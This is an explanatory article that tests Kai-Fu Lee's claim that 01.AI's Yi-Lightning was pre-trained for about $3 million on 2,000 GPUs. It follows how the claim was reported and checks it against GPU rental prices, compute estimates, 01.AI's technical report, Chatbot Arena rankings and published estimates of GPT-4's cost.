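# Kai-Fu Lee's claim that Yi-Lightning was trained for about $3 million

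## What Lee said, and when

In October 2024 Kai-Fu Lee, the head of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said that his engineers had pre-trained a new language model, Yi-Lightning, on 2,000 processors for a little over $3 million. By the end of the month he was comparing that sum with $80 to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and the technology press repeated the comparison. It became an early example in the debate over how far Chinese developers could get under US limits on chip exports, about two months before another Chinese company, DeepSeek, published its better-known figure of $5.6 million. Lee made the claim several times, but his wording varied, and the versions differ on what the $3 million paid for.

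### Lee and 01.AI

Lee was already well known when he founded 01.AI in 2023. His speaker's biography for the US-Asia Technology Management Center's *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025) lists a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, senior posts at Apple and Microsoft, the presidency of Google China, and then Sinovation Ventures, an investment firm managing $3 billion. The Decoder reported that 01.AI passed a valuation of $1 billion in less than eight months, and Alibaba led a $250 million funding round. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) described a company that wanted to make AI affordable and had no wish to build the largest models. Lee also told Fortune that he would start looking for new investors by the end of the year. He therefore had a commercial interest in the cost figures he gave in October, though that is no reason to disbelieve him.

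### What the terms mean

A large language model gets most of its ability from pre-training, the first and largest stage, which adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until it is good at predicting what comes next in a huge collection of text. Later stages, together called post-training, train the model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Yi-Lightning went through both.

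The work runs on GPUs, processors that perform many simple calculations at once, in this case Nvidia's data-centre chips. A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, so 100 GPUs running for ten hours use 1,000 GPU-hours. Companies rent these chips by the hour, so it is easy to convert GPU-hours into a cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates the cost of a training run by multiplying its GPU-hours by an hourly price. It treats the final training run as only part of a developer's spending on computing for research and development.

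The distinction matters because engineers run trials before the production run, the full-scale pass on the whole cluster that yields the model they release. They try designs on small models, abandon some runs and restart others. A price for the production run excludes those trials, as well as salaries, data and post-training.

Two more terms, mixture of experts and inference, come up whenever Lee explains his costs. Yi-Lightning is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into separate blocks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. Such a model can have a great many parameters but do only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Developers pay for it by the token, a fragment of text that averages somewhat less than an English word, and prices are usually quoted per million tokens.

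### The launch, 16 October

Lee gave the earliest version of the claim on the day 01.AI launched Yi-Lightning. According to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024), he said the company's pre-training used 2,000 GPUs, took one and a half months and cost over three million dollars. He put this at 1 to 2 percent of the cost of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI.

TMTPost gives no dollar figure for Grok. If the percentage is right, Grok cost between $150 million and $300 million, or a little more. But Lee may have been comparing numbers of chips, not costs. In the same conversation, he said others were training on 100,000 GPUs while 01.AI used 2,000, or 2 percent as many.

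Lee gave a more precise answer in the same session, but later English-language coverage left it out. TMTPost had asked about reports that some of China's six leading model start-ups were giving up pre-training. Lee replied that money was no obstacle for any of them, since 01.AI's "production run for pre-training costs three to four million dollars per training session". As far as a spoken remark can settle it, the figure covers one full-scale run, and the company pays it again for each new one. Lee also gave a range here, with $3 million at the low end.

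The English text is a rough translation, in which 01.AI appears as "Zero One Infinity" and "Zero One Everything", so not every word is reliable. But "production run" is an industry term that a translator is unlikely to have invented. It also fits the context, because Lee was arguing that any well-funded start-up could afford pre-training, and the cost of a run was the natural figure to support that.

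### The newspaper report and the podcast

Three days later, on 19 October, the Financial Times published an article by Eleanor Olcott on how Chinese AI groups were driving down the cost of their models. In November, Griffin (2024) retold the story in *Hammered by GPU sanctions Chinese firms cut AI inference costs by 90%*. Griffin wrote that Yi-Lightning cost $3 million to "pre-train", and explained this as the initial training before fine-tuning. Griffin therefore still limited the claim to one stage of training, but changed "over three million" to $3 million and left out the month and a half and the production run. Griffin compared the figure with the cost of OpenAI's large models in general, more than $200 million each, rather than with Grok or GPT-4.

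At about the same time, Lee recorded a long interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis for the podcast Moonshots (2024). It came out in December, but Diamandis mentions that the two will share a stage in Saudi Arabia in about ten days, which dates the recording to around 20 October. The interview is the fullest account in Lee's own words. He said that pre-training had cost a little over $3 million, or 3 percent of what GPT-4 cost to train. He counted three or four people in the pre-training team, perhaps ten in post-training and perhaps another ten in infrastructure. His cost figure was therefore for pre-training, though by his count more people worked on post-training.

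Here Lee compared his model with GPT-4 instead of Grok, and he no longer used the same term for both costs: he gave the cost of pre-training his own model but the cost of training OpenAI's. Whether that makes much difference depends on what the GPT-4 figure includes, which he did not explain.

Lee also used the figure of 2,000 GPUs in two ways. He gave it as the number of chips 01.AI used for its production runs, but a minute later in the interview he recalled telling his engineers that 2,000 GPUs were all they had. If he meant both literally, the experiments ran on the same machines as the production runs and took up time that the price of one run cannot cover. He came close to saying that the machines were shared when he credited fast infrastructure with letting the team "train multiple times to learn more and to do research".

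### The Riyadh panel and the video clip

Most people saw the version in a short video clip posted by the account @tsarnick. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs*, published in mid-November, quoted Lee from that clip and dated the remarks to "this week", though they were about two weeks old. The clip almost certainly shows a panel at the Future Investment Initiative, an annual investors' conference in Saudi Arabia, where Lee gave the same $3 million, the same range for GPT-4 and the same figure for inference. Moonshots' *Top Minds in AI Explain What's Coming After GPT-4o* (2024) dates that session to 30 October. The podcast released its recording on 12 November, which would explain why the remarks surfaced then.

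On stage, Lee said his friends in Silicon Valley were shocked by both the model's performance and its training cost. He said "we trained the model with only $3 million", whereas GPT-4 had cost $80 to $100 million. He also mentioned a rumour that GPT-5 was costing about $1 billion.

Tom's Hardware cut off the next part of the quotation mid-sentence. In its version, Lee says he believes in the scaling law, the observation that models improve predictably as developers put more computing into them, and then appears to say that with excellent engineering "it is not the case". TechRadar's *OpenAI spent $80M to $100M training GPT-4* printed the rest of the sentence, in which Lee denied that developers have to spend a billion dollars to get a great model. That is a much milder claim, and it is compatible with the scaling law.

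### From one run to a whole model

Lee's claim became broader while the figure stayed about the same. On 16 October, he gave $3 million to $4 million as the cost of a production run. A few days later, $3 million, or a little more, was the cost of pre-training. By 30 October, the claim was that this sum had "trained the model". Tom's Hardware then used the phrase "GPT-4 rival" in its headline, and TechRadar wrote that 01.AI had trained Yi-Lightning "with a budget of just $3 million and 2,000 GPUs".

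Lee himself broadened the claim more than the journalists did. He said "pre-train" on the podcast but "trained" on the panel, and the investors in the audience could not have known that he had earlier meant something narrower. People in the field often say "training cost" when they mean the cost of computing for the final run, so the looser wording may not have been an attempt to mislead, but anyone else would take the phrase to mean the cost of making the model.

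The press added the words "budget" and "rival". A budget is what a company sets aside for a project, and Lee had not given one. "Rival" is a judgement about quality. Lee had encouraged it by telling Diamandis that Yi-Lightning beat GPT-4, and the two outlets supported it by citing the model's sixth place in a public ranking. But the headline presents the model's quality and its cost as a single fact, when they are separate matters.

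Later accounts gave fewer details that would help an outsider check the sum. The month and a half appears in TMTPost's account of the launch but in none of the later versions, and neither Tom's Hardware nor TechRadar could name the type of GPU. ApX, a website that grades AI models partly on how much their makers disclose, does name a chip. It mentions third-party reports of 2,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading training chip of that generation, running for one month at a cost of about $5 million. This is thin evidence, because ApX does not trace the figures to Lee, and both the duration and the price conflict with what he said at the launch. His own figures from 16 October are therefore the better ones to test.

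### The other number: ten or fourteen cents

Nearly every report of the $3 million training cost also gave a figure for the cost of inference. The two figures are independent, because a model can be expensive to train and cheap to run, or the reverse, but readers could easily take them for parts of one claim.

At the launch, Lee announced a price of 0.99 yuan per million tokens and insisted that 01.AI was not selling at a loss. That was about 14 US cents at the exchange rate of the time, the figure Griffin gives. On the panel, Lee spoke of 10 cents. He explained to Diamandis that a million tokens cost 01.AI 10 cents to produce and that it charges 14. That leaves a gross margin of a little under 30 percent, which Lee described as not big.

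Both outlets nevertheless compared the ten-cent cost with the prices other companies charge, and called it about a thirtieth of the usual rate. The fraction seems to have come from the proper comparison, between prices. OpenAI charged developers $4.40 per million tokens for GPT-4o, its main model at the time, which is about 31 times Yi-Lightning's price of 14 cents but 44 times the ten-cent cost.

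Lee also overstated how fast the price had fallen, claiming in the interview that it had dropped fifty-fold over the past year. Yi-Lightning's predecessor, Yi-Large, cost $1.40 per million tokens in June 2024, and Yi-Lightning cost ten cents about four months later, a 14-fold decrease. The chart that he and Diamandis were discussing reaches roughly fifty-fold only by including a forecast of three cents for June 2025.

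The more consequential confusion is about the engineering. Lee's account of how 01.AI saved money is mostly about inference. He told Diamandis that his team first asked which chips would be available in four months, planned a computer with as much memory as possible, and rewrote their inference software so that its speed depended more on memory than on raw calculation. He said they asked the modelling team only afterwards for the largest model that would fit on the machine. On the panel, he gave a shorter version that mentioned a multi-layer cache (a store of intermediate results that saves the system from recomputing them) and a purpose-built inference engine.

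TechRadar summarised these measures as leading to "optimized training processes". In the longer quotation in Tom's Hardware, Lee introduces them with the words "our inference is designed by", which TechRadar's shortened quotation leaves out. The caches and the memory-heavy computers help to explain the ten cents but do very little to explain the $3 million. Lee gave less detail about the training cost. He mentioned a new mixture-of-experts design, better data, fast infrastructure and a small team, but didn't say how much any of them saved.

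## Whether 2,000 GPUs and $3 million fit together

Lee gave the number of chips, the duration and the total cost, but no hourly price. Two thousand GPUs running day and night for 45 days use 2,000 × 45 × 24 = 2.16 million GPU-hours, so $3 million works out to about $1.39 per GPU-hour. The true price must have been a little higher, since Lee said "over three million". At $4 million, the top of the range he gave the same day, it would be $1.85.

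*Compute-intensive models*, a public database kept by Epoch AI, lists Yi-Lightning's training time as one month on 2,000 H100s and cites a post by Lee on X. The one-month figure on the ApX page therefore probably came from Lee after all, and he seems to have given two durations, one 50% longer than the other. He may have been rounding, or the shorter figure may cover only the main part of pre-training. Thirty days on 2,000 GPUs is 1.44 million GPU-hours, so $3 million works out to about $2.08 per GPU-hour.

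### What H100s cost to rent in 2024

Five days before the launch, Cheah (2024), in *$2 H100s*, described a collapse in rental prices. H100s that had rented for more than $8 an hour in 2023 cost about $2.85 at the start of 2024. By August, people who wanted a few chips for a few days or weeks could find them for $1 to $2 an hour.

Those bargains are a poor guide to what 01.AI would have paid. A run on 2,000 GPUs needs about 250 eight-GPU servers joined by fast network links, and Cheah expected big clusters to keep renting for $2.90 or more per GPU per hour because customers who need one have no alternative. He also calculated that anyone who bought a new H100 in 2024 and rented it out for less than $1.65 an hour would lose money over five years. A supplier with newly bought chips would therefore have lost money renting them to 01.AI at $1.39.

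Prices in China were lower. In the autumn of 2024, KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* put the monthly rent of an H100 at about 75,000 yuan ($10,500), down from 120,000 to 180,000 yuan earlier in the year. The article gives these prices as "per card", which must be a mistake, because a single chip would then rent for more than $14 an hour. TechSpot gives 75,000 yuan as the monthly rent of a server with eight GPUs. At 730 hours a month, that is about $1.80 per GPU-hour.

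Rental prices for an older chip support the same conclusion. According to GZERO Media, the Financial Times found that a server with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, rented for $6 an hour in China and about $10 in the United States. Applying that discount of about 40 percent to Cheah's $2.90 gives $1.74. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a range of $1.50 to $3.00 when they estimated training costs for two other Chinese developers in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

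| Price per GPU-hour | Where the price comes from | 30 days | 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Low end of the range in Denain and Wu | $2.2 million | $3.2 million |
| $1.80 | H100s in China, autumn 2024, from KrASIA | $2.6 million | $3.9 million |
| $2.00 | Approximate market rate in Cheah | $2.9 million | $4.3 million |
| $2.90 | Big clusters in Cheah | $4.2 million | $6.3 million |

At the Chinese price, a 30-day run would cost $2.6 million and a 45-day run $3.9 million. Lee's figure of "a little over $3 million" is therefore believable, though 45 days of training would cost that little only at a lower chip price.

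The cost also depends on when the run took place. 01.AI's training data included web pages collected up to early 2024, so the run happened between then and October, while GPU rental prices were falling fast. At the prices KrASIA reports for early 2024, 45 days would have cost about $6 million to $9 million. But 01.AI may have paid less than the market rate. Fortune reported in May 2024 that Alibaba, an investor with a cloud business, had supplied it with H100s, and Alibaba might well have offered a discount. That is a guess, but a discount of about a fifth on $1.80 per GPU-hour would bring the cost of a 45-day run down to roughly $3 million.

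### The purchase-price objection

Anton Shilov objected in Tom's Hardware that Lee's numbers "do not add up". He wrote that an H100 costs around $30,000, so 2,000 of them would cost $6 million. At that price they would actually cost $60 million, which is 20 times Lee's figure rather than twice, so the error made his objection look much weaker than it could have been.

Comparing Lee's figure with the $60 million price of the GPUs is a mistake, because the machines were used for only six weeks of their working life. Cheah assumes that a GPU lasts five years. Spreading $60 million evenly over that time gives a share of about $1.5 million for 45 days. The GPUs also need servers, networking and a building, and Cheah puts the full cost at $50,000 or more per GPU before electricity and cooling. At $50,000, the cluster costs $100 million and the 45-day share is about $2.5 million. An owner who kept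 the machines busy could therefore arrive at something close to Lee's figure by ordinary accounting. If the cluster lasted three years instead of five, the share would rise to about $4.1 million.

01.AI does not seem to have owned the chips. When a rumour spread in January 2025 that it had sold its GPUs to Alibaba, Lee said in KrASIA's interview *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, "We don't own GPUs, so it's impossible for us to sell them." The article adds that the company trained its models on cloud services. Lee was denying a rumour nearly three months after Yi-Lightning's launch, but he described this as the company's general arrangement.

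It is a little hard to reconcile with his remark on the podcast that his engineers had only 2,000 GPUs, which sounds like a fixed stock. A long lease on a dedicated cluster would explain both statements. KrASIA reports that Chinese AI firms renting Nvidia cards had typically signed annual contracts for many servers at once.

The $60 million is the capital that somebody had to put up before 01.AI could use the cluster. If 01.AI was renting, the cloud provider paid it and could recover it from other customers in later years.

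### How much computation the run could buy

GPU-hours also limit how much arithmetic a run can do. Researchers count this in FLOP, single operations on decimal numbers. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion of them per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real runs fall well short of the peak, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large runs. With an assumed 35 percent, the sum for 45 days (3,888,000 seconds) is:

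2,000 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 3,888,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Thirty days of training gives about 1.8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Both figures could be too high if some of the chips were H800s, the version with slower links that Nvidia made for China. Fortune reported that 01.AI used H800s alongside its H100s, and Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pre-training on H800s.

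In *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI estimates that training Yi-Lightning took 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on 2,000 H100s running for one month at 30 percent utilisation. Epoch AI labels the estimate "Confident", meaning that the true value should be within a factor of three, and the 45-day figure falls within that range. But the estimate doesn't independently support Lee's claim, because Epoch AI took the number of chips and the duration from his post. Anyone who knew how many parameters the model uses on each token and how many tokens it was trained on could calculate the total independently, because training takes roughly six operations per token for each of those parameters.

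The same database does show that this amount of compute is reasonable for a model of this type. DeepSeek-V2.5, a Chinese mixture of experts released a month before Yi-Lightning, uses 21 billion parameters on each token and took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. DBRX, from the American company Databricks, uses 36 billion and took about 2.6 × 10²⁴. The two possible durations of Lee's run give almost exactly these totals. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, took 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 14 times the total for a 45-day run. The choice of a mixture of experts therefore largely explains how a run of this size could produce a competitive model.

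In explaining how it searched for models above 10²⁵ FLOP, however, Epoch AI names Yi-Lightning as one of those "known to be trained with just under" that amount. The estimate in its own database entry is less than a sixth of the threshold. The hardware could not have come close either. Running at their full 16-bit peak for 45 days, 2,000 H100s would reach only 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 35 percent utilisation they would need about 167 days to reach 10²⁵. If the remark were accurate, Lee's account would be badly wrong. The remark is more likely to be loose wording in a note about search methods, and the database entry deserves more weight because it includes a calculation.

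### What 01.AI's engineers disclosed

01.AI published the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* in December 2024. The report confirms that the model is a mixture of experts and that 01.AI's engineers worked with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. It says their methods "substantially reduce" the cost of training but doesn't give the cost. It also omits the number of parameters, total training tokens, GPUs and GPU-hours. Outsiders could have checked Lee's claim independently if they had the number of active parameters and training tokens. The report is consistent with the claim but doesn't give enough information to test it.

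It does explain some of the ways in which the team kept its GPUs busy. In a mixture of experts, different GPUs hold different experts. If the router, the part that assigns tokens to experts, favours a few of them, the GPUs that hold those experts fall behind and the others wait. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

penalty = α × N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is the penalty's weight. The penalty is smallest when every expert gets an equal share. 01.AI's engineers found it too restrictive when applied across all experts, so they gave it a very low weight and added two versions, one that works within groups of experts and one that works within smaller partitions of those groups. The partition version got a thousand times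 the weight of the original. They also divided their experts into smaller units, which tends to improve a model, but stopped when further division would have slowed training too much. They do not say how many GPU-hours any of this saved.

01.AI reports goodput, the share of a cluster's time spent on productive work rather than on faults, restarts and saving, of more than 99 percent, against levels above 90 percent at Meta, Google and Alibaba. Part of the gain came from saving the model's state to memory first, which cut each interruption from several minutes to between three and five seconds. At 90 percent, a 45-day run would have taken about four and a half days longer. The improvement therefore saves around a tenth of the bill, which is useful but too little to explain a cost many times lower than a competitor's. Goodput is also separate from utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum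 arithmetic that the cluster performs. A cluster can be at work 99 percent of the time and still have a utilisation of only 35 percent.

The training speed-up of up to 70 percent applies to long-context training, an extra stage that extends the amount of text the model can handle at once to 64,000 tokens. That stage used 20 billion tokens. According to Epoch AI's database, 01.AI trained its earlier Yi models on about 3 trillion. Even if Yi-Lightning was trained on no more than that, the long-context stage added less than 1 percent to the token count. Long sequences take more computation per token, but the speed-up must still have had little effect on the total cost.

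Most of the other savings in the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* concern inference. The engineers cut the memory needed to cache intermediate results by up to 82.8 percent, chiefly by limiting most layers to nearby text and by sharing the cache between layers. They also rewrote the scheduling of requests so that GPUs reach 95 percent utilisation under heavy demand, where they say conventional systems usually stay below 70 percent. The 95 percent is the share of time the chips are in use while serving users, so it doesn't justify raising the 35 percent assumed above for training.

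The engineers report 1,200 trillion operations per second on each GPU for the mixture-of-experts calculation, using 8-bit numbers, which Hopper chips process faster than 16-bit ones. It is unclear whether they also trained in 8-bit, because they list the figure under inference but mention their training infrastructure in the same passage. If they did, the run could have done more arithmetic for the same money.

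### What a run cost leaves out

The price of a production run excludes some of the work that 01.AI's engineers describe. They settled the mixture of training data through "extensive experimentation", and used labels from smaller Yi models to train classifiers that sort the data. They designed the last stage of pre-training, about an eighth of all the tokens, so that they could repeat it for different uses. If one pass through pre-training cost $3 million, each repeat would add about $375,000, and it is unclear whether Lee's figure includes any repeats.

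Post-training added to the cost. The team fine-tuned Yi-Lightning on 1.3 million examples, largely to improve its mathematics and coding, and then on another 300,000 general examples. They used human judgements of its answers to train a second model that scores responses. Then they trained Yi-Lightning to prefer the higher-scoring answers, first on a fixed set and then in two further rounds for which it generated 16 candidate answers to every prompt. Many of the fine-tuning examples were synthetic, and for general tasks the team had "multiple advanced models", which they don't name, write the responses. If some of these models belonged to other companies, 01.AI also benefited from training those companies had paid for.

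Wages probably cost more than Lee's count of three or four people in pre-training suggests. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* lists 11 people under pre-training and 41 contributors in all, though some may have worked on the model only part of the time.

The best evidence on how far the computing costs of development exceed those of the final training run comes from two of 01.AI's Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared each company's spending on research and development computing over a year with the estimated cost of the final training runs for its released models. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of the total at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. For OpenAI in 2024, the share was 9.6 percent.

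If $3 million was a similar share of 01.AI's spending, the company's research computing came to between $13 million and $24 million. This range is rough because the percentages cover all the models a company released in a year and count post-training as part of the final run, which Lee did not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model; without its video models, the share drops to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu point out that a company following the leaders might need fewer experiments because it can learn from what others have tried, but of the two Chinese companies, only MiniMax fits that pattern.

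Developers find the wider cost hard to state. In November 2025, a figure of $4.6 million circulated for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said the figure was not official. Yicai's *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* quotes him as saying that training cost is hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments".

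If 01.AI leased the GPUs, it could calculate its computing cost more simply from the rent. At $1.80 per GPU-hour, renting 2,000 GPUs for a year would cost about $31.5 million, including time spent on experiments and weeks when the GPUs sat idle.

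## Whether the comparison with GPT-4 is fair

Lee told Diamandis that Yi-Lightning beat GPT-4 and cost about 3 percent as much to pre-train. But the published evidence on quality mostly concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, while the $80 to $100 million figure is for the original GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. Together, the two comparisons suggest that 01.AI matched a 2024 OpenAI model for about a thirtieth of its cost, but OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4o cost.

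### The Arena result

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Simply averaging each model's wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to estimate players' strength from the results of their games, which Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, set out in detail. If A and B are two models' scores, the chance that voters prefer the first is:

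1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Yi-Lightning entered the ranking on 16 October 2024 with 1287 points, tied for sixth place with xAI's Grok-2. The May version of GPT-4o was seventh with 1285. By the formula, a two-point lead means that voters would choose Yi-Lightning over GPT-4o about 50.3 percent of the time. The lead is smaller than the margin of error. Singh and colleagues approximate the standard error of a score as 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and about two points after 30,000. Voters therefore seem to have liked the two models equally.

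According to the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report*, the model ranked second for requests in Chinese, third in mathematics and in longer conversations, and fourth in coding and hard prompts. Its overall rank therefore didn't depend only on Chinese speakers, though they probably helped.

### Tests with fixed answers

01.AI's engineers also ran four standard tests whose scoring doesn't depend on human preferences. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, MATH of competition math problems, and HumanEval of short programming tasks. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions that a computer can check, such as a word limit. All scores are percentages.

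| Test | Yi-Lightning | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1-405B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 50.9 | 51.9 | 57.8 | 53.0 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| MATH | 76.4 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 | 82.7 | 73.9 |
| HumanEval | 83.5 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 84.1 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 |

Yi-Lightning is level with GPT-4o in science and mathematics but clearly behind in programming and in following exact instructions. It did better on four other tests graded by GPT-4o itself, beating GPT-4o on WildBench and MT-Bench and trailing slightly on the other two. The engineers say the version they serve to customers, which sold for 14 cents per million tokens, gives up some accuracy for speed and may score slightly lower than the one in the table.

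01.AI explains the gap between votes and test scores by saying that its developers paid more attention to their own human assessments than to academic benchmarks. For example, they did not force the model to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, because they thought this would make its answers less varied. That can't be the whole explanation, since Yi-Lightning did best against GPT-4o in mathematics. Their broader claim that training on human feedback was key to the Arena result is more convincing, because the Arena measures human preference.

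The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* has no scores for the original GPT-4. But GPT-4o was its successor, so a model that comes close to GPT-4o probably beats the GPT-4 of 2022. Lee's claim about quality is believable if he meant that older model.

### The criticism of Arena rankings

In April 2025, Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Cohere, argued that the Arena favoured a few large companies. Between January and March 2025 they sampled about 5,900 of its contests and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

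LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said any developer could test variants, and that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain fades as new votes come in. A formula from Singh and colleagues gives about 18 points for the same case. Their simulations show much larger gains when the variants differ in real strength, but in that case, as LMArena replied, the developer is partly picking its best model.

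None of this is evidence against 01.AI. The sampling began more than two months after Yi-Lightning's debut, and the researchers did not identify any private models from 01.AI, although they could not trace 14 other models. Even if selection had raised Yi-Lightning's score by 11 points, its true score would still give it nearly 49 percent of votes against GPT-4o. But it might have ranked several places lower, so the claim that it was sixth in the world is less certain than the claim that it was about as popular as GPT-4o.

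The criticism that developers can train for the Arena is more relevant. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate against a Meta model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena objected that an AI model, not people, judges Arena-Hard. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can get better at Arena-style requests without getting better in general, which may partly explain why Yi-Lightning does better with voters than in programming tests.

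Preference tuning is legitimate if the developer discloses it. In April 2025 the Arena criticised Meta for not making clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. 01.AI described its preference training in its report.

### Where the $80 to $100 million comes from

Lee gave no source for his GPT-4 figure, but its size has two likely explanations. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated GPT-4's cost in several ways. Their preferred method adds the value the hardware lost during the final training run to the cost of electricity, and gives $40 million, assuming that chips lose about 28 percent of their value each year as better ones appear. Multiplying GPU-hours by cloud rental prices gives results about twice as high on average,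 which would put GPT-4 near $80 million, the bottom of Lee's range. The 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a widely read survey, used the rental method.

Lee's figure for GPT-4 may instead cover more than one run. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development, including experiments and fine-tuning, at $90 million, which is in the middle of Lee's range. If Lee meant that kind of figure, he was comparing the cost of one pre-training run for Yi-Lightning with the computing cost of the entire GPT-4 project.

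Staff costs would add a good deal more. Across the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the development cost. If the same share applies to GPT-4, developing it cost roughly $140 million to $190 million.

The same methods can be applied to Yi-Lightning. At $30,000 per chip, plus Cottier and colleagues' allowances for servers and networking, 2,000 H100s would cost about $120 million new. At the depreciation rate they assume, this hardware would be worth about $75 million by mid-2024, a year and a half after the chips became available. A run of 30 to 45 days would then cost $2 million to $3 million, mostly in depreciation, with a little for electricity.

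| What the comparison covers | GPT-4 | Yi-Lightning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's figures | $80–100 million | $3 million | 27–33 |
| Hardware wear and electricity, final run | $40 million | $2–3 million | 13–20 |
| Computing for the whole development | $90 million | $13–24 million | 4–7 |
| Buying the hardware | $800 million | $120 million | 7 |

The third row is the least certain, because Yi-Lightning's range depends on the assumption that 01.AI divided its computing between final runs and research much as MiniMax and Z.ai did. The GPT-4 estimates are also uncertain, and Cottier and colleagues say their preferred method could be wrong by a factor of three or four. Still, Yi-Lightning is much cheaper in every row, and Lee's version of the comparison has the largest ratio.

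### How much of the gap is computing

In *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 25,000 A100s. Yi-Lightning's run could have used about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it lasted 45 days or 1.8 × 10²⁴ if it lasted 30, so GPT-4 used 8 to 12 times as much computing. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 24.

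That leaves a factor of about two to four between the compute ratio and Lee's dollar ratio. Most of it comes from the chips. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, against 989 trillion for an H100. At 35 percent utilisation, GPT-4 would have needed about 53 million A100-hours. If those cost $80 million, OpenAI paid about $1.50 per hour. Lee's figures imply $1.39 per H100-hour for a 45-day run, so 01.AI paid slightly less for an hour on a chip that was 3.2 times as fast. For that version of the run, the whole ratio breaks down as follows:

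7.8 (less computing) × 3.2 (faster chips) × 1.08 (cheaper hours) ≈ 27

If the run took only 30 days, 01.AI used less computing but paid a higher rate, about $2.08 per GPU-hour. GPT-4 would then have used nearly 12 times as much compute, and the faster chips and hourly prices together would contribute only a factor of 2.3 to the cost difference.

01.AI's engineering had little to do with the part of the saving that came from cheaper computing, since better hardware was available to every developer who could buy it. Cottier and colleagues assume that GPUs deliver about 38 percent more arithmetic per dollar each year, or 1.9 times as much after two years. That figure is for 32-bit precision, and they note that the move to lower precision would make progress faster. The slump in rental prices and the lower prices in China can account for the rest of the drop in computing costs.

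### What two years of better methods are worth

The 8- to 12-fold difference in computing reflects engineering both at 01.AI and elsewhere. Improvements in model design, training data and training methods let developers get the same performance from less computing, which researchers call algorithmic progress. The two training runs were about two years apart. If Yi-Lightning was only as good as GPT-4, the computing needed for that level of performance fell by a factor of 2.8 to 3.4 per year, and by more if Yi-Lightning was better.

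Progress does seem to have been fast, judging by models trained with similar amounts of computing. *Compute-intensive models* puts Google's PaLM (April 2022), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (November 2022) and Databricks' DBRX (March 2024) at between 2.5 and 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, close to the total for a 45-day run of Yi-Lightning. Databricks said that DBRX surpassed GPT-3.5. Seven months after DBRX's release, Yi-Lightning was level with GPT-4o among Arena voters.

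DeepSeek-V2.5 is a better check, because Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train it doesn't depend on anything Lee said. Training it took about a twelfth as much computing as GPT-4, and it came within three points of Yi-Lightning on every test in the table except GPQA, where it was 8.5 points behind. Two Chinese companies therefore got broadly similar results with similar amounts of computing within about a month of each other. This makes Lee's figure more believable, though it also makes 01.AI's achievement less unusual.

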